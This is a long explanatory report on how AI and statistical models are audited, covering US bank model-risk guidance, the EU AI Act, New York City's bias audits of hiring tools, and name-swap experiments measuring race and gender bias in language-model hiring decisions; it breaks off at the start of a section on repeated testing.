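Banks have the longest experience of checking models they depend on. US supervisors issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued broader guidance known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval.

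Validators examine whether the model's design and data suit its purpose. They also compare its predictions with what happened, which banks call outcomes analysis, and keep monitoring the model in use because borrowers and the economy change. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, but 290 default instead of the expected 200. If defaults were independent of each other, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so an excess of 90 would mean something is wrong.

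| Borrowers | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied in a branch | 8,000 | 160 | 165 |
| Applied online | 2,000 | 40 | 125 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 290 |

The model works well for branch customers but badly underestimates the risk of online ones. The bank might have built the model before it took online applications, and a validator who examined the design could have noticed this before any loan went bad.

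A validator also needs enough influence to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about appropriate changes. An auditor can check the records for evidence of this influence. If validators raised 30 objections last year and the bank changed no model as a result, either the validators had little influence or their objections were minor.

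This is a much stronger form of process review than a certificate, because it includes testing against real outcomes. Other firms can't always test this way. An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, just as a bank never learns whether the people it refused a loan would have repaid it. The guidance is also meant mainly to protect the bank from loss and bad decisions. A model that predicts defaults accurately can pass validation and still approve one group far less often than another, which is a matter for lending discrimination law.

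### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The new guidance keeps the main validation methods and effective challenge. Banks remain responsible for models they buy from vendors, as Credit Benchmark's *SR 26-2 Model Risk Management* notes.

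SR 26-2 has a narrower scope than SR 11-7. Management Solutions, a consultancy that compared the two texts, found no size threshold in SR 11-7, whereas the agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance generally doesn't apply to models at smaller banks unless the bank has significant exposure to model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives examples of such exposure, including heavy use of complex models and business outside traditional community banking. The new definition of a model also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

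SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, according to the summary in daily.dev's *What changes with SR 26-2 model risk management guidance*, the timing depends on how important the model is, and validators' independence depends more on the rigour of their work than on whom they report to. That approach to independence may suit a small team with good people, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because they can see reporting lines on an organisation chart but have to read the validation itself to judge its rigour.

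The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical credit score but not the bank's customer service chatbot. Banks are still responsible for controlling the chatbot, and a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* leaves them to decide on suitable controls for excluded tools under their own risk management. But outsiders lose the shared reference point they had for judging those controls, just as banks may be about to use these systems for more important decisions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*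 (2026) cites an OCC report that foresees banks extending generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions and lists validation among the unsolved problems.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's November notice, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), concerns a separate consultation about banks' suppliers. Meanwhile, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about advanced AI, for example about whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

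The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what the OCC previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. That simple agent might not count as a model under the definition in SR 26-2.

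Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that the framework creates no requirements for banks. Most of the framework's suggestions describe what a bank "may" do, such as documenting which data an agent can open and when a person must step in. An OCC examination that ends without criticism therefore does not show that a bank's chatbot met a fixed standard. State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have been developing their own approach. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

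### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements, before putting it on the market. Tools for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and their providers do the assessment themselves.

The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. An outside assessor, called a notified body, has a role for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices, where EU product law may already require one.

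The CE mark on a résumé tool will therefore mean that the provider has judged its own product to comply. The assessment does involve the model, since the Act requires testing it against measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance and that suit the intended purpose. But a provider could choose a threshold that is easy to meet, much as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. Authorities can later ask for the documentation and challenge the provider's conclusion.

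European standards should limit this discretion. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they will set out how providers can comply, and that following them will create a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't by itself give a provider that presumption.

The deadlines for the high-risk obligations moved partly because the standards were not ready in time. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. A provider that advertises its hiring tool in December 2026 as compliant with the high-risk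 rules is describing its preparations for duties that don't yet apply.

### Internal and ethics-based audits

Researchers were working on audits inside firms well before these rules. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, many of them then at Google, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside a system's development. The auditors first decide which of the firm's principles and which possible harms are relevant. They then identify who is building the system and whom it could affect, collect the design documents, and test the system, including with cases chosen to make it fail. Finally, they compare their findings with the firm's principles and decide what must change before release, or whether to release the system at all.

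The internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed combines a review of the process with tests of the model, and internal auditors have access to both. It also produces a record while decisions can still be changed, so the auditors don't have to reconstruct the reasoning later. But Raji and colleagues illustrated it with projects at an imaginary company, so they couldn't show whether a real company would stop a profitable product on its auditors' advice. They also recognised that internal auditors may share the interests and blind spots of the people they audit.

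For *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit, which compares a firm's conduct with ethical principles. AstraZeneca's main difficulties were ordinary management ones, such as applying the same standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover, and measuring actual outcomes. Most earlier research had concentrated on metrics and ways of presenting results.

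Deciding what an audit should cover is still difficult. AstraZeneca had to settle which of its systems an AI audit should include, a vendor seeking AIUC-1 certification decides what counts as an agent, and US banks now have to work out which of their tools are still "models". A tool that falls outside the definition may get no review at all, and readers of a clean report will not know this unless the report lists what the auditors left out.

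Measuring outcomes has proved at least as hard. The ICO's later audits of recruitment tools are good evidence that outside reviewers can find weak procedures and get firms to agree to change them. But the number of accepted recommendations doesn't measure how many applicants were treated more fairly.

### Do good procedures lead to good outcomes?

A test covers one version of one system, while a procedure also applies to next year's version and to systems the firm hasn't bought yet. Process review can also find the cause of a failure. If a test shows that version 4.2 of the résumé tool has an impact ratio of 0.73, the provider can repair that version, and if a review then shows that nobody is assigned to test updates, the provider can prevent the same fault in later ones. Procedures matter even for a model that works, because a sound model can still be high-risk if people misapply it, as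 the Federal Reserve's guidance recognises.

The objection is that a firm can have good paperwork and still get bad results. In January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new method of estimating how much one of the bank's trading portfolios could lose in a day. The bank's investigation, published in 2013, found that the method relied on copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers when its author had meant to use their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake probably halved the estimate of volatility. The new, lower risk figure helped bring the portfolio back within its limit, and the portfolio later lost about $6.2 billion.

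A separate team had approved the model, but the reviewers had relied on limited testing of it against past results. An auditor would have learned this by reading the approval, but not by checking only that it existed. The case is therefore stronger evidence against process reviews that check only whether a procedure exists than against those that examine how well people carried it out.

No published study seems to compare the AI of firms with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Research on older management standards, which work in much the same way, is moderately encouraging. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that adopters of ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, were more likely to survive and grew faster than similar firms. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury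 costs did not. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 US industrial sites and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified sites did.

Better-run firms may be more likely to seek certification, which could explain part of these differences, although both studies tried to allow for that. The results may also not apply well to AI. Potoski and Prakash could compare emissions because large US industrial sites have to report them whether or not they are certified. A similar study of hiring tools would need comparable impact ratios from many firms, with and without certificates.

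## What do compulsory bias audits of hiring tools measure?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish impact ratios for some of the software they use to choose between job applicants. It was the first law to make bias audits of commercial hiring tools compulsory, so it is the best test so far of what such audits can establish.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to assess people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the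 tool, and tell them what the tool will assess. The vendor has none of these duties, even if it arranged the audit. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If an audit shows that a tool advances women at half the rate of men, the employer can publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking a law against discrimination, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, would handle that complaint.

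### How auditors calculate the ratios

For a tool that advances or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

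Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. If the tool advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78, low enough to be flagged under the rule.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, though the employer may have a good explanation, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that the tool is lawful. The rule's standing in federal enforcement is uncertain. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning harm to a group whether or not the employer intended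 it. By contrast, JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes amendments that can make an employer liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless the employer shows that the tool is related to the job and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

A Local Law 144 audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios. It does not have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

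Even this simple formula leaves room for interpretation. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The audits came from 44 reports, with each combination of tool, job, employer and year counted as a separate audit. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the group with the highest rate is always the reference.

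The usual cause was disagreement about which groups could serve as the reference. Suppose a tool advances 40% of White applicants, 34% of Black applicants, and three of the five Native Hawaiian applicants in a pool of 1,000. If the auditor uses the Native Hawaiian rate of 60% as the reference, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.57. If the auditor drops that group, the ratio for Black applicants rises to 0.85. If the auditor uses White applicants as the reference but still reports the Native Hawaiian group, that group's ratio is 1.5. Dropping the group is reasonable because five people are too few to judge every other group against, but the smallest groups then often get no figure.

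### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't tell an employer their sex or race. A Local Law 144 audit leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. The department doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing details with software.

Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 8 of 40 applicants who did not record their sex. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the sex of those 40 applicants.

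| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| 20 men and 20 women, with four of each advanced | 54 of 120 | 46 of 120 | 0.85 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 140 | 0.71 |
| Eight men, all advanced, and 32 women, all rejected | 58 of 108 | 42 of 132 | 0.59 |

The last row is unlikely, but the published summary doesn't rule it out. The auditor could warn readers without guessing anyone's sex. The tool advanced 46% of the applicants who recorded their sex and only 20% of those who did not, so the two groups clearly differ in some way that affects the tool's selections. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report rates for applicants whose demographic details are unknown, which the law doesn't require.

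In the collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, far more applicants lacked this data than had it. The researchers calculated how much the missing data could change each group's impact ratio. They assigned every applicant with missing data to that group, assumed first that the tool had rejected them all and then that it had advanced them all, and kept the other groups' selection rates fixed. In the example above, the women's selection rate could then range from 42/140 to 82/140, and their impact ratio from 0.60 to 1.17.

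By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the same missing applicants can't belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. These results mean that a published ratio of, say, 0.85 often can't show that a tool meets the four-fifths rule, but they don't estimate how many tools really fall below 0.8.

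### The median and the employer's real cut-off

The scoring rate has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how far above the median applicants score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the tool has in effect selected 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

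A count at the median can mislead even when the auditor makes no mistake. Men's scores could be more spread out than women's, with more men at both the top and the bottom, and the count would miss it. A tool could also have a poor ratio at the median even though equal numbers of men and women reach the top 20.

Few employers have a reason to use the median as their cut-off. With 2,000 applicants for one job, it would leave 1,000 to interview. Employers that use the same tool also set different cut-offs, so the same scores can lead to a fair-looking shortlist at one firm and a lopsided one at another. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report gaps at every point in the range of scores. An employer could start with the cut-off it uses. If its recruiters work down the ranking until they have enough candidates, the auditor could report the ratio for the top 5%, 10% and 25%.

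### Whose applications are in the data?

The law doesn't require the audit on an employer's website to describe that employer's own applicants. Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, but these can come from many employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers in the pool need not have been hiring for the same kind of job.

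Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a tool advances 50 of an employer's 100 male applicants and 30 of its 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.60. At the other employers in the pool, it advances 2,450 of 4,900 men and 2,254 of 4,900 women. The pooled totals are 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,284 of 5,000 women, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.91.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. They thought that reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, likely included results from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the law allows employers to pool data, but someone who applied to two of these companies could mistake their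 reports for two separate pieces of evidence.

If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standard for significance and no requirements for test data, except that the summary should explain the data's source. About 16% of the 44 reports used test data, and for another 9% the researchers couldn't tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

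Some of the test data was close to worthless. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores give every large group about the same scoring rate, whatever the real tool does, so a ratio near 1 from such a test is not evidence about the tool. Another audit used test data that produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Good test data can be useful, particularly for a tool that nobody has used yet, but readers need to know how the auditor made it.

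### What the published ratios look like

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each breakdown separately, treating one tool's results by sex and by race as two sets, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the sets. None of these low ratios came from a breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

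An audit with 23 ratios has many chances to contain a low one, and some of the groups are very small, so these results do not establish that half of the tools discriminate. The ratios by sex were all above 0.8, but given the missing data and the use of the median, this does not establish that the tools are safe for women.

The reports also left out much of what a reader would need to interpret the ratios. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the jobs concerned, and in 86% they couldn't identify the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish that date. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 results came from the applicants or from an update to the tool. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address,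 which erased the earlier one.

Despite these gaps, some firms drew very broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic details for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything. Two of the study's six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the counts.

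### Employers that publish nothing

The collection includes only employers that chose to publish. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), tried to find out how many did. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

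These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit somewhere hard to find. Most importantly, the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's own judgment. The city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

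Suppose the employer with the résumé tool also hires for an office in New York. The same tool needs an audit if recruiters give its ranking more weight than anything else, but not if they give equal weight to a phone call with the applicant. So human review, which firms present as a guardrail, can free an employer from the duty to audit. Yet in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, a biased model reversed the gender bias in professionals' choices even though they followed it only loosely. The city's definition could easily exclude a tool with that much influence.

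Employers also have reasons to avoid publishing an audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year-long violation could cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish their results. An employer with a poor ratio might therefore decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, or accept the risk of a fine.

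Good results are hard to interpret because employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. The researchers suggest that this discretion may help explain the high share. If employers with bad results are less likely to publish them, the published ratios will be better than those of hiring tools in general.

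The 96% figure is compatible with the later finding that 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8, because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them was. Real ratios for the same tool are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how both findings can be true. Vendors and critics could therefore each truthfully cite the finding that supports their case.

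### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

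Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible breaches of Local Law 144 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. They are not evidence that 17 tools discriminated. But the department had found only one possible breach where state auditors found 17, so a department check was weak evidence that an audit had met even the law's modest requirements. The department had a workbook for such investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it made little use of either.

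The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The city's 311 helpline is one likely reason for the low number. When the Comptroller's staff called it to report problems with hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a missing audit unless they know that a tool assessed them and that the law covered it.

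The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

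The department has become more active in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use, although the department's priorities also include pricing and subscriptions. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). This approach could help with missing or defective audits, but even if perfectly enforced, Local Law 144 would still allow an employer to use a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5.

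City legislators are considering stronger measures. One bill, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this could amount to a system of prior approval and could cover low-risk software (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). It would prefer risk assessments and documentation, limited to high-risk uses. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), a more modest measure, orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

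Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required notice about AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Publishing audit figures is not a defense to a discrimination charge in Illinois.

### The case for the law

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it produced public data where there had been none. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the city was drafting its rules, emphasised that employers would have to account for how their systems behave towards real job seekers. Most of the published audits use records of real applicants, which few outsiders could have obtained otherwise. Critics depend on the law too, since Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing details only because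 it makes employers report how many applicants the ratios leave out.

The law also requires employers to publish impact ratios for hiring software, but no law requires them to do so for recruiters who read résumés without a tool, so an applicant who avoids the software cannot know whether the alternative is fairer. Firms may report more honest figures under a law that requires only disclosure than under one with a pass mark, since a firm whose tool scores 0.78 has less reason to search for a dataset that raises the score to 0.81.

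These benefits depend on someone being able to find and use the figures. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours searching for them. An applicant has perhaps ten days. Wright and colleagues also found that the audits and notices were too hard to find and use to help job seekers much. The law sets no pass mark, so pressure on employers has to come from applicants who go elsewhere, customers who demand better tools, or regulators who act under other laws. The public evidence doesn't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

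Many of the faults would be fairly easy to fix. Auditors could report the tool's version, the employer's share of any pooled data, the selection rate for applicants with unknown details, and the ratio at the real cut-off. Unlike setting a pass mark, reporting these details doesn't require agreement on what makes a hiring tool fair. Gerchick and colleagues also propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. A register would show who has an audit, but it could show who needs one only if employers also had to declare the tools they consider exempt.

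## How much can tests on a sample of cases prove?

New York's audits compare real applicants, who differ in many ways besides sex and race. If a tool shortlists fewer women than men, an auditor can't tell from the ratio whether the tool responds to sex or to something else in the applications, such as experience. To find out, the auditor can run a correspondence experiment, submitting cases that differ in only one personal attribute and comparing the outcomes. Social scientists who test employers this way send out fictitious résumés. To test software, the auditor needs only black-box access and can submit thousands of cases with little effort.

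### How a correspondence experiment works

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. They limited the sample to the 801 applicants who had submitted a résumé and a recorded video interview, transcribed the interviews, and had the language model GPT-3.5 rate each applicant from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating of 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants received a 4 or 5 more often. The estimates were imprecise, and the differences could have reflected bias or differences in qualifications.

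The researchers then removed names, pronouns, colleges and other clues to race or sex, such as a mention of a husband, from the applications. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, each with a name that strongly signals the group. To check that the signal worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched. Eight models then rated the applications. Women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally received moderately higher ratings than White ones. Qualifications could not explain these gaps, because they were the same in every version of an application.

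The wording of the instructions might have explained the results, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded instructions, without the interviews, and with a mostly White district in West Virginia named instead of the Texas one. The pattern persisted, even when they told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a larger and simpler test. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but their names signalled different races. The researchers tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs each, using a yes-or-no question about whether each candidate should get a telephone interview.

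Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, there were 1,396 such pairs. Only the White candidate got a "yes" in 953 of them, and only the Black candidate in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total of 24,024 pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White candidates. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers at 108 large US firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

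Both teams tested a version of GPT-3.5. It favoured women and minority candidates for the Texas teaching jobs, but men and White candidates for the entry-level jobs. The studies used different jobs, application materials and answer formats, and perhaps different versions of the model. An employer therefore can't tell from either study how its own résumé tool behaves, even if the tool uses GPT-3.5.

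An audit's findings also depend on which outcome it measures. Botelho and Wang (2026), in *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, had GPT evaluate identical startup pitches under different founders' names, 26,000 times in all. Founders from underrepresented minorities did not receive systematically lower scores. GPT ranked them last less often, but they were no more likely to win. Being ranked last less often would therefore not help these founders with an investor who funds only the winner, and an auditor who compared only average scores would miss this pattern.

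Changing one word in a prompt can reveal a gap in the advice models give men and women. Foltyn and Olsson (2026) asked 33 models for investment advice and changed only "man" to "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds. Giving the models more information about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A finding of no problems may hold only for the set-up that the auditor tried. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) reports tests of six models on 1,388 vehicle claims. When the models saw both the claimant's name and an account of the accident, as in a conventional audit, none treated men and women significantly differently, but three did under other set-ups. Most of the bias concerned non-binary claimants and people whose gender was not specified, and a test that compares only men with women leaves out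 both groups.

### Why equal treatment can still lead to unequal outcomes

Suppose a tool ignores names, rejects everyone who has had a career break and shortlists half of the rest. If 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have had a break, the tool shortlists 45 men and 35 women, an impact ratio of 0.78. A correspondence experiment that changed only the name would find no gap, because both candidates in every pair would get the same decision.

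Gaebler and colleagues saw a similar effect in the real applications they studied. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues hardly changed the impact ratios. The researchers could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained, perhaps from jobs that mostly women hold or from the way people spoke in interviews. A name-swap test that finds no difference is good evidence that the tool doesn't react to names, but an auditor also has to examine real applications to learn how real applicants fare.

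### Small samples and rare failures

If a tool approves about half of the people in each of two groups and the auditor tests n cases per group, the margin of error on the gap between the approval rates is about 1.96 × √(0.5/n) at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 cases per group, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. If the tool approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the measured gap is 10 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anything from 4 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's.

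| Cases in each of two groups | Margin of error on the gap | Highest plausible failure rate if no test failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | 7 points | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.015% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Matched pairs need fewer cases for the same precision, because the two candidates have the same qualifications and usually get the same answer. Suppose a tool gives a matched man and woman different answers in 10 of 100 pairs, favouring the man in eight and the woman in two. The gap is 6 points, with a margin of about 6 points instead of the 14 for unmatched candidates. Matching is partly why Gao and colleagues could measure a gap of 2.12 points to within about 0.3.

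The last column of the table covers failures of any kind, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Suppose an auditor runs 300 random tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate could therefore still be near 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n, so supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

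This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the auditor recognises every failure. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten questions would support a much weaker conclusion. The limit is also looser for any subgroup. If only 30 of the 300 tests were in Spanish, the failure rate in Spanish could be almost 10%.

When a result is this uncertain, the verdict depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption plays the role of a legal presumption. If the rules presume that a tool is fair until an auditor shows otherwise, the tool with a measured gap of 10 points and a margin of 14 passes, because the true gap may be zero. If the provider has to show that the gap is below 5 points, the same tool fails on the same data. A small sample thus helps whichever side the presumption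 favours, and the auditor should settle the presumption and the sample size before the test.

### Why one answer per question misleads

The ShellBench agents often passed a task on one try and failed it on another, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and ran each question six times.

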